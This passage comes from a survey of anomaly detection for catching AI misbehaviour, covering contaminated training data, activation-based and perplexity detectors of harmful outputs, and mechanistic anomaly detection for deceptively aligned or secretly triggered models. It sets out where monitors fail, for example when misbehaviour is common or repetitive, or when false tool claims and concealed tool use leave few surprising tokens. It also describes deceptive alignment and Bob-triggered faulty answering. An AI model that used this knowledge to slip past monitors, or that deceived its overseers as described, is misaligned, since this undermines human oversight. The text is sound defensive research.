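At 40% contamination, ordinary answers are still the majority, but they vary in 30 directions, so most of them are farther from the mean than the copies are. The loop labels 400 ordinary answers anomalous, which leaves "normal" data that are 67% misbehaviour. The next centre is closer to the copies, so the next round makes the same mistake by a wider margin. A method that deletes the answers it labels anomalous would go wrong in the same way, raising contamination from 40% to 67%.

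At 60%, the loop labels every ordinary answer anomalous. It also has to label 200 of the 600 copies anomalous, because α requires 600 anomalies in all. Identical answers have identical features, so those 200 cannot move away from c separately from the other 400. The 400 labelled normal outweigh them, so all 600 move toward c and the finished detector gives misbehaviour the lowest anomaly scores.

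The order reverses when 30 exceeds 100(1 − 2ε), or above 35% contamination. The threshold would be 10% with 80 coordinates and just below 50% with one. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network also changes its features during training, but they show that a correct α cannot make up for a wrong first ranking.

### Methods that do not need the ratio

Since operators rarely know the contamination, some methods avoid asking for it. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, give each training item a weight

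w = 1/(1 + e^(a(s − m))),

where s is the item's current anomaly score, m is the median score and a depends on the spread of the scores. They retrain the detector with these weights, compute new scores and repeat. This improved three kinds of neural detector on datasets with between 0.1% and 31.6% contamination.

The median replaces the ratio, so roughly half of the data always get a weight above 0.5, however many items are anomalous. If 60% of a pool were misbehaviour, a fifth of this trusted half would be misbehaviour even with a perfect ranking, and all of it would be with the reversed ranking from the last calculation.

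Masakuna and colleagues (2026) clean the data before a detector is trained on it. They train an autoencoder, which compresses each item and then reconstructs it, for only ten iterations, and after each one they record the cosine similarity between each item and its reconstruction. For each item, they then compute the standard deviation of the changes in this similarity, which is high when the reconstruction fluctuates a lot. They use an isolation forest to find outliers among these standard deviations and delete the corresponding items. Any detector can then be trained on the remaining items.

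Across ten datasets, the cleaning raised F1 by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal items. The local outlier factor improved especially on the heart recordings, where its average F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.70. The method also deletes some items from data that were already clean. It doesn't need the ratio, but the researchers chose the final detectors' thresholds using a validation set, which an operator may not have.

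Near-copies are a problem for this method too. Their reconstruction histories are almost identical, and so are their standard deviations, so 300 refund answers would form a dense clump that the isolation forest could easily miss. Masakuna and colleagues attribute the method's trouble at high contamination to its assumption that anomalies are rare.

#### A slowly averaged teacher

*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) trains a network on noisy copies of the data to estimate the gradient of the log density, which points towards denser regions. The anomaly score is the length of this gradient, which tends to be large in sparse regions. For contaminated data, the method adds a "teacher", a copy of the network whose weights are a slow running average of the original's. Before each training step, the teacher scores the current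 batch, and the method drops the items that appear to lie in sparse regions.

This filter raised the mean AUC-PR on the 57 datasets of ADBench from 0.188 to 0.343, the best result among 14 methods. AUC-PR is the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of anomalies detected. A random ranking scores about the share of anomalies in the test data. The minimum covariance determinant, a decades-old method, still had the highest AUROC. The two measures can favour different methods because AUC-PR depends more heavily on the top of the ranking.

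Scoring by the gradient has a weakness of its own when misbehaviour forms a separate cluster. Near such a cluster, the density of the pool is approximately εp₁(x), so

log q(x) ≈ log ε + log p₁(x).

The first term is constant, so it drops out of the gradient. With a perfectly trained network, an item at the cluster's centre therefore scores close to zero whether the cluster makes up 1% or 40% of the data. The teacher would then keep the near-copies and drop unusual but harmless outputs. A real network may learn a 1% cluster too poorly to give its centre such a low score, but this becomes less likely as the cluster grows.

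### Whether normal items are learned first

Behind many of these methods lies an assumption that researchers call inlier priority: a network learns to handle normal items first because they contribute most of the training signal. Each training step follows the average pull of all the items,

(1 − ε)g₀ + εg₁,

where g₀ is the average pull of the normal items and g₁ that of the misbehaving ones. If the two have equal strength, normal items contribute nine times as much as misbehaviour at 10% contamination, 1.5 times as much at 40% and only two thirds as much at 60%.

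But the strengths need not be equal. Varied normal items pull the network in different directions and partly cancel out, while near-copies all pull it the same way. If cancellation makes g₀ half as strong as g₁, misbehaviour has the greater influence once ε exceeds one third. The network could then learn repetitive misbehaviour first, even though most items are normal. The video results fit this explanation, though they don't test it directly.

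When more than half of an unlabelled pool is misbehaviour, the assumption that most of the data is normal fails, for the same reason that no robust estimate of a centre has a breakdown point above one half.

### Correcting the scores with outside evidence

One way past this limit is to bring in information from outside the pool. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, leave the contaminated detector as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Their method, EPHAD, needs neither the contamination ratio nor the training data. If s(x) is the detector's normality score (its anomaly score with the sign reversed), the corrected score is

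s(x) + T(x)/β.

T(x) is the evidence, a number that is higher for items that appear normal on other grounds. A smaller β gives the evidence more influence, and the default is 0.5.

For a density detector, the correction multiplies the estimated density by e^(T(x)/β) and rescales the result. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that this brings the estimate closer to the true density of normal items exactly when the average of T/β over normal items exceeds the logarithm of the average of e^(T/β) over the contaminated density. Roughly, T has to be consistently higher for normal items than for the pool as a whole. The condition sets no upper limit on contamination.

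In the kernel density example, at 30% contamination, the centre of a tight refund cluster looked more normal than any ordinary answer. If the evidence is perfect (T = 1 for ordinary answers and T = 0 for refund answers) and β = 0.5, the correction multiplies the density of ordinary answers by about 7.4 relative to refund answers. Only about 7% of ordinary answers then look more anomalous than the centre of the cluster. At 60% contamination the figure is 38%, and a smaller β would reduce it.

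Real evidence is less reliable. In tests at 10% contamination, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.20 on the musk dataset, meaning it usually ranked normal points as more anomalous than the anomalies. Evidence from an isolation forest, which scored 0.99 by itself, raised it to 0.89. On breast cancer data, evidence from the local outlier factor, which scored 0.46 by itself, lowered an isolation forest's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.64.

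An operator without labels can't easily tell which of these two situations applies. Patra and Ben Taieb therefore also tried setting β automatically, by giving more influence to whichever source made more confident predictions. This limited the harm on the breast cancer data, where the AUROC stayed at 0.98, but made the improvement on musk smaller, with an AUROC of 0.78.

Both sources of evidence in these examples are anomaly detectors that learn from the same batch they score. If most of that batch is misbehaviour, the evidence will be wrong for the same reasons as the original detector.

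Using knowledge of the task avoids this circularity. Patra and Ben Taieb applied two rules about normal operation to thermal images of a solar power plant: temperatures should not jump between consecutive images or stray far from the day's average. The rules alone had an AUROC of only 0.695, but using them with a detector trained on contaminated data raised its AUROC from 0.905 to 0.935, close to the 0.949 it achieved with clean training data.

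For ordinary photographs, the evidence came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, such as a description of a flawless or damaged object. On CIFAR-10, correcting one detector with CLIP raised its score from 0.655 to 0.974, but CLIP alone scored 0.986, so the original detector added nothing. On a set of metal parts, CLIP alone scored only 0.600, and a detector corrected with it scored 0.599. The same type of detector scored 0.923 with soft latent outlier exposure.

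Patra and Ben Taieb varied contamination only between 0% and 15%, so only the theory suggests that the method works at higher levels. For AI outputs, the evidence could come from a language model that classifies each action as suspicious or not, or from a detector calibrated with a few labelled unsafe outputs. If the language model assesses each action separately, its classification does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is. But it still has to recognise the misbehaviour, and the language model that Zhong and colleagues used did not flag the git log command.

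## Experiments on harmful language-model outputs

Experiments on harmful text usually start from a clean reference set, unlike the experiments that plant anomalies in the training data. Researchers fit a detector to text they have sorted as harmless, then test it on a mixture that may be mostly harmful. These experiments show whether harmful text is unusual enough to detect, which must be true before contamination matters.

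### Detectors that see only the text

Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested every combination of ten detectors and 33 kinds of embedding on twelve tasks. In each task, the detector learned from normal text, such as abstracts of psychology papers, then had to pick out other kinds of text from a test set. Anomalies made up between 12% and 62.5% of each test set and none of the training data.

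Only one task resembles a search for harmful content. Each detector trains on 3,000 legitimate text messages and then looks for spam among 2,534 new messages, 29% of which are spam. The embedding mattered more than the detector. With GloVe, a word-by-word embedding from 2014, the ten detectors had an average AUROC of 0.40, so they tended to rate spam as more normal than legitimate messages even though the training data contained no spam. The average was 0.65 with OpenAI's largest embedding model and 0.91 with a version of Llama 2 adapted for embeddings. The detectors' averages across all the embeddings ranged only from 0.60 to 0.82, and every detector reached about 0.90 or more with its best embedding.

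Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors have no advantage over simpler ones on embeddings from large language models. Their results support this for nearest neighbours, which averaged 0.91 over the twelve tasks with the best embedding for each, compared with 0.89 for an autoencoder and 0.85 for Deep SVDD. But isolation forest, also a simpler detector, averaged only 0.81, below all three deep detectors in the comparison. An operator would probably get lower scores than these, because choosing the best embedding for each task requires labelled anomalies.

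In the film-review experiments, the detectors learned from positive reviews and had to find negative ones. On the larger of the two review datasets, the best embedding gave an average AUROC of 0.72. On the smaller one, the averages for all 33 embeddings fell between 0.44 and 0.57. Positive and negative reviews probably lie close together in most embeddings because they share their subject, vocabulary and style, as do true and false answers to the same question.

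Unsupervised detectors lack information about which differences matter. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors trained on normal text with language models that received only the names of the categories. Given the name of the normal category, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.93 on film reviews, against 0.74 for the best trained detector, but only 0.79 on spam, against 0.94. When the prompt also named the anomalous category, GPT-4o scored 0.97 on reviews and 0.99 on spam. The text therefore contained enough information to separate the groups, but an operator must already know what to look for to name the anomaly.

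### Why fluent harmful text looks probable

A language model can also act as a density detector, because it gives every text a probability. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁, …, w_T, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity measures how hard a text's tokens are to predict, on average, from the tokens before them, so garbled text has high perplexity. A fluent recipe for a poison has much the same grammar as a recipe for soup, and its words are fairly easy to predict once it has named the ingredients. Language models also write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so a similar model will usually assign high probability to their harmful outputs too.

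An operator can make perplexity more sensitive by training the scoring model further on safe conversations, so that it assigns safe wording a higher probability. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this as an addition to a guard model in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). The guard model was a supervised classifier that they trained on 85,164 labelled conversations. The test conversations contained kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data. The table gives detection rates with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

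| Misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) | 46.3% | 61.1% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% |
| False claims about tools or their results | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues traced the difference to the number of surprising tokens. A flattering reply contains many unusual words. In one example of misbehaviour with tools, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, the only tool it has. Few tokens in that conversation are surprising, so averaging dilutes their effect.

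The dilution can be strong. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If a 200-token conversation contains a four-token false claim with a surprise of 6 per token, the average rises to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8.0. Ordinary conversations probably differ from one another by more than that. If half of the tokens are instead flattery with a surprise of 3 each, the perplexity rises to 12.2.

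### Scoring the model's activations

Another option is to score the activations of the model that wrote the response. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested this on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each response, they recorded the activations in one layer at the final token, where the network can draw on all the preceding text. Xiao and Fan got better results in most cases from the last token than from an average over all tokens.

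Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe responses for each model. Some answered ordinary questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Others were harmless responses from the same benchmarks that supplied the unsafe ones, including the model's own refusals of harmful requests. The team fitted the detectors to 80% of the safe responses and kept the rest for testing.

The test data included about 314,000 unsafe items of three kinds: responses to requests for harmful content, toxic or hateful language, and responses to attacks produced by eight jailbreak methods. These made up about 88% of all test items. The reference set was clean, so this high prevalence did not affect what the detectors learned as normal.

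#### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network typically spreads many concepts over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Wang and colleagues used the same technique to find the "toxic persona" feature. For activations a, the autoencoder computes features z and then a reconstruction â:

z = max(0, W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂z + b₂.

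Training chooses the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few for each response. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 66 are active in an average response. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a piece of code, but training doesn't guarantee this.

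#### Clustering and masking

The simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors then works as follows:

1. Divide the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts from random centres, assigns every response to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its responses, and repeats.
2. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe responses. Keep the 25 to 400 most frequent features and ignore the others. This selection is called a mask.
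3. Assign each new response to the cluster with the nearest centre, using all the features.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the response and that centre over the features in the mask. The total is the anomaly score.

Clustering allows for several kinds of normal response, so a piece of code doesn't look anomalous just because it differs from a refusal. The mask removes noise from rarely active features. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical example in which one feature separates safe from unsafe responses perfectly and many others fire at random. With 16,384 random features, their formulas make each one fire in one response out of 128, with a strength of about 0.3. On average, the useful feature adds 1.75 more to an unsafe response's distance than to a safe one's, but the random features add noise with a standard deviation of 3.3. The AUROC is about 0.65 without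 a mask, but a mask that keeps only the most frequent feature, which is the useful one here, gives a perfect ranking.

For each cluster, the second detector learns a mask that selects the features the autoencoder needs to reconstruct the cluster's safe responses. For four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder's weights for each cluster. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which should be higher for responses unlike those in the cluster.

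### How well the detectors worked

Chen and colleagues compared their detectors with five standard detectors and a supervised probe. For each measure, the table gives the best result from any unsupervised detector. All figures are averages over the three kinds of harm.

| Model | AUROC, best unsupervised | AUROC, supervised probe | Detection at 5% false alarms, best unsupervised | Detection at 5% false alarms, supervised probe |
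|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 35.9% | 87.6% |

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised detector's AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.08 below the probe's. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 28% to 54% of the unsafe responses, while the probe missed 4% to 10%. On each of these models, the unsupervised detector missed at least five times as many as the probe. Unsupervised detection worked much less well on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.98 there, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect unsafe responses.

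Chen and colleagues' simpler detector had an AUROC of about 0.91 on both Ministral and Qwen3, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 67.5% of unsafe responses on Ministral and 42.9% on Qwen3.

Older methods performed almost as well as the new ones. Averaged over the five larger models, Chen and colleagues' two detectors had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.903 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. The mixture was the best method on Qwen3 and GPT-oss.

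The mask raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other models. Choosing the most frequent features separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole reference set, lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. These results support removing noisy features but give only mixed support to the idea that each cluster needs its own mask.

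#### The failure of Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD did worst. Its AUROC was 0.39 on both Ministral and Qwen3 and no higher than 0.67 on any model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught between 2% and 12% of unsafe responses, and on three of the models it caught fewer than random flagging would. Its results also varied widely between runs on the same model.

This failure may be a partial form of the collapse that Deep SVDD is prone to, in which the network discards whatever distinguishes the two groups and still does well on its objective. Contamination cannot explain it, because the reference set was clean. Deep SVDD did better in *Text-ADBench*, so the failure may also depend on the data and settings.

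#### Familiar features at unusual strengths

Chen and colleagues also checked whether unsafe responses activate different features from safe ones. Within each cluster, they listed the features in the mask active in more than half of the safe responses and did the same for the unsafe responses. In the median cluster, the overlap between the two lists was at least 94% on every model. On Llama 3, summed over all clusters, 67 features were on both lists, 3 only on the safe list and 2 only on the unsafe list.

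The unsafe responses stood out mainly by how strongly they activated these shared features. A detector that flags only new features would miss most of the unsafe responses. This fits the perplexity results, where fluent harmful text consists largely of familiar parts.

### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

A clean reference set may omit some kinds of harmless text. To test the effect of such text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations raised it to 98.4%.

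Feng and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6% by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, and the average detection rate for misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. But an operator first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that they are harmless, and the next unfamiliar language or task may require the same work.

In a larger test, Chen and colleagues added two sources to the safe test data: 10,042 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark on picking the sensible continuation of an everyday description, and 43,835 ordinary requests for help from a collection of conversations. Neither source was in the reference set. The simpler detector's AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models, and below 0.5 on three of them.

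These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test also pools all the unsafe responses instead of giving the three kinds of harm equal weight. The false-alarm rates show the effect of the unfamiliar text more clearly:

| Model | AUROC with unfamiliar harmless text | Share of unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% |
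| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% |

With one threshold for all the text, the detector flagged 5% of familiar safe responses. On four of the models, it also flagged most of the unfamiliar harmless text, and it caught no more than 30% of the pooled unsafe responses on any model. When the three kinds of harm counted equally, it caught between 26% and 68%, so it probably missed most of the responses in the largest category of harm.

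The detector would have sent reviewers many outputs that were unusual but harmless. Raising the threshold would shorten the review queue but let more unsafe responses through. Chen and colleagues warn that such a detector, used alone, could be less safe than a well-calibrated supervised classifier, and they do not recommend it as a replacement.

#### Calibration with few labels

Part of the problem is that the same threshold is applied to very different clusters. In Llama 3, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe responses. In 71 of them, the threshold was higher than every safe score, so it flagged no familiar safe responses. In another seven, it was lower than the median safe score, so it flagged more than half of the familiar safe responses in each.

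Chen and colleagues corrected this with labels. They labelled 1% of the unsafe responses, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text and half of the familiar safe data. For each cluster c, they then converted the anomaly score s into an estimated probability of harm,

1/(1 + e^(−(a_c s + b_c))),

and fitted a_c and b_c to the labelled items in that cluster. A penalty pulls these numbers towards values fitted to all the clusters together, so that a cluster with few labels doesn't get an extreme correction. The number a_c can also be negative, which reverses the ranking in a cluster where unsafe responses lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

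The correction must differ between clusters to change the AUROC, because a single increasing formula would leave the ranking unchanged. It worked well because the unsafe responses and the unfamiliar harmless text occupied different clusters. Across the models, half of the unsafe responses fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless text fell in one to three. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any model.

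After calibration, the simpler detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99, and it beat the supervised probe on four of the six models. It caught between 68% and 98% of the unsafe responses and flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. With only about ten labelled examples of each, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89.

#### Whether this is still unsupervised

The calibrated detector is effectively a small supervised classifier built on top of an unsupervised one, because it learns from labelled examples which clusters tend to contain harm. One per cent of the data still amounts to about 3,100 unsafe responses and 540 unfamiliar harmless ones, though a company could afford to label that many. The labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle another unfamiliar kind of harmless text or a new kind of harm. A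 new kind of harm could even become harder to catch if it landed in a cluster calibrated as harmless.

The uncalibrated results also relied on labels. Somebody had to separate the benchmarks' safe items from the unsafe ones to build the reference set. Chen and colleagues then chose the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, and the scores depended heavily on those settings. On Ministral, the simpler detector scored 0.91 with 50 clusters but only 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, it scored 0.38 with a 50-feature mask and 0.92 with a 200-feature mask. Chen and colleagues also used labels when they decided not to adjust the autoencoder for each cluster, because doing so lowered the second detector's AUROC on GPT-oss from 0.92 to 0.82.

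They did not tune the layer in this way, but a separate test shows how much the choice can matter. On jailbreak attacks against Llama 3, the simpler detector scored 0.96 with their chosen layer, 25, and 0.80 with layer 24. An operator without labelled examples of harm could not reliably discover such a difference.

Feng and colleagues' results also depend on the labels used to train their guard model. The guard model alone detected 38.8% of misbehaviour on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance based on its activations raised this to 44.8%, but the same distance based on the original model, before training on safety labels, raised it only to 39.4%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on activations shaped by labelled examples.

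### If the reference set contained harmful outputs

Chen and colleagues did not test a contaminated reference set in their main experiments or appendices. Feng and colleagues also fitted their perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors only to safe conversations. The published details still allow rough estimates of the effect of contamination.

The Swahili result suggests that very little contamination could be enough to make unusual conversations look ordinary. Suppose a Mahalanobis detector learns from 40,000 safe conversations and 20 others that share an unusual feature, which shifts them all in the same direction. The contamination ε is then 0.05%. The 20 conversations increase the measured variation in that direction, so the shift can contribute at most about √(1/ε), or 45, to a distance, however large the shift is. Distances in separate directions combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so a conversation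 that would otherwise be at 60 rises only to 75, which is within the typical range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues give.

This may be why 20 Swahili conversations stopped most of the false alarms. If 20 unnoticed harmful conversations shared a similar shift, they could likewise stop the detector from flagging that kind of harm. Harmful conversations that differ from safe ones in many separate directions would weaken the detector less.

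Clustering creates a similar weakness. One of the clusters in Llama 3 contained 60,372 unsafe responses and 510 safe ones. The cluster therefore held about 19% of the unsafe responses but, if the 510 came from the held-out fifth of the safe data, only 1.2% of the safe ones. If the reference set had the same clusters and about 6% contamination, half of this cluster would be unsafe. Its centre would then lie midway between the two groups, and any more contamination would move it closer to the unsafe responses. A detector could fail on about a fifth of all harmful outputs with overall contamination still well below 10%.

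With a clean reference set, the same concentration could help an operator who counts how many outputs fall into each cluster. If half of the new outputs were unsafe, this cluster would hold about eight times as many outputs as expected from the reference set. At 1% prevalence it would hold only about 15% more, which is easy to miss in a small batch. High counts alone would not show that the outputs were harmful, because unfamiliar harmless text also concentrates in a few clusters. Someone would still have to read a few responses from each cluster with more outputs than expected.

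## Experiments on deceptive or secretly triggered behaviour

Some misbehaviour leaves no trace in the text, so neither a reviewer who reads the answer nor a detector that compares texts will find it. For example, a model can reach the right answer by a faulty method, or answer honestly only because it expects somebody to check. Its activations may still show that it produced the answer in an unusual way.

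### Flagging unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a form of anomaly detection for this problem in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model predicts a picture of an intact diamond if the diamond will stay where it is, but also if a thief will replace it with a good fake or tamper with the cameras.

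ARC suggests starting from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would try to explain, in terms of the model's internal computation, why it predicts an intact diamond in those cases. They would then check whether the same explanation holds for each new prediction, and flag the prediction if it doesn't. The method looks for anomalies in how the model processes an input, so the input can be ordinary.

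ARC hoped that anomaly detection would also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. Such a model might answer honestly until its release and then start to lie. Its lies could look plausible, but it would be giving its answers for a new reason.

The proposal allows for some training cases in which the diamond appears safe for a bad reason. The operator picks an ε larger than the share of such cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. If any of these sets fails to explain a new prediction, the operator treats the prediction as suspect. In the simplest version, where each case has a single reason, this means flagging every reason that accounts for at most ε of the training cases.

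Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (60% of cases), because a lock holds (30%), because a guard intervenes (9%) or because of tampering (1%). With ε at 2%, the method flags only tampering. If tampering rises to 10% and the other reasons shrink in proportion, ε has to exceed 10% to catch it, and the method then flags the guard too. At 40% tampering, even the most common good reason covers only 36% of cases, so the method has to flag everything to catch tampering. Common misbehaviour in the training data therefore makes this method raise too many false alarms to be useful, unlike a density detector, which misses the misbehaviour.

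ARC warns that the method may also flag good solutions that are unusual. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any training case, for example, a clever new defence against a thief would be as unfamiliar as tampering.

Another obstacle was that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" in 2022. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the organisation's more recent plan, which is to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. Experimenters have mostly instead used the simpler method of measuring how far a model's activations are from its activations on trusted examples.

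### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this substitute on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to answer true-or-false questions in two ways, depending on the person named in the question. A question might ask whether that person thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The target answer was the true one if the name was among 16 "Alice" names, but followed a faulty rule, which is right only some of the time, if it was among 16 "Bob" names.

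The detectors learned from the models' activations on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice names and no Bob names. They then scored questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve new Alice names and twelve Bob names. An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. With more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

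The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over all the detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
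| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but an operator without labelled Bob cases wouldn't know which detector was best. On the other tasks, the averages for Llama were all close to chance.

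Three of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. On hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions, so there was no odd behaviour to find. The science questions were also flawed, because more than 99% of the easy ones were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. But Llama learned both ways of answering for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

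EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, concluded in a project update that a model could develop odd behaviour that matters in practice but that these detectors would not reliably find. It based this on Llama, which was less "quirky" than Mistral on the difficult tasks but still "unambiguously quirky". The group gave the work lower priority afterwards. Llama was also the more capable of the two models, which would be worrying if it were part of a trend, but two models are too few to tell.

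#### What the detectors picked up

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so some test questions match ARC's problem exactly, with a correct answer reached by a faulty method. Detection worked about as well on these questions as on those where Bob was wrong. For example, using the local outlier factor on activations, the AUROC for Mistral was 0.84 when Bob was right and 0.81 when he was wrong. For Llama, it was 0.76 and 0.77.

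The detectors may have responded to the names rather than to a faulty method, so these results may support ARC's idea less than they appear to. On modular addition, Mistral failed to learn a clear difference between Alice and Bob, yet the best detector separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. It can hardly have detected a faulty method that the model wasn't using. Training had taught the model to group the Bob names, so they probably had something in common in its activations, which a detector could also use on other tasks.

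The distance between the two groups in activation space predicted the results well. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = (squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations) / (total variance of the activations).

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an Alice question then averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. At S = 0.01, a Bob question adds only about 41 to this distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. At S = 0.1, it adds about 420, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

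Even at S = 0.01, the averages of the two groups lie 6.4 standard deviations apart along one direction, so a supervised probe that had learned this direction would separate the groups almost perfectly. The unsupervised detector has no labels to identify this direction, and random variation in the other 4,095 directions obscures the difference.

#### Why combining detectors added little

The detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts unfamiliar features in a sparse autoencoder. This suggests that an operator would gain little by combining them, although two detectors with equal scores can miss different items. Johnston and colleagues also concluded that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions.

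Detectors based on attribution patching were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if one altered part of its activations, for instance by setting that part to its average value. An earlier EleutherAI update shows that attribution can help on a task where activations alone fail. For sentence implication on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 with activations and 0.93 with one form of attribution. Over all tasks, however, combining the two lowered the score from 0.87 for activations alone to 0.85 or 0.84, depending on how the team combined them.

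### When detectors could also see the Bob cases

Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that learned from all the test questions as well as the easy Alice questions. The training data marked which set each question came from but had no labels for Alice and Bob. The researchers do not give the exact share of Bob questions in the test data, but they note that their work reverses the usual assumption that anomalies are rare. The table compares AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

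| Detector | Learned from | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | easy Alice questions | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Best detector of this kind | easy Alice questions | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy | easy Alice questions and unlabelled test questions | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | easy Alice questions and unlabelled test questions | 0.828 | not reported |
| Gaussian mixture | easy Alice questions and unlabelled test questions | 0.778 | not reported |

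The best result therefore came from a detector that had seen many unlabelled Bob cases. Masking would have the opposite effect, but the finding fits the theoretical result on comparing outputs with a cleaner reference set. EleutherAI's earlier update found a similar gap on Mistral, where the best detector that used a whole batch scored 0.94 and the best one that judged questions one at a time scored 0.87.

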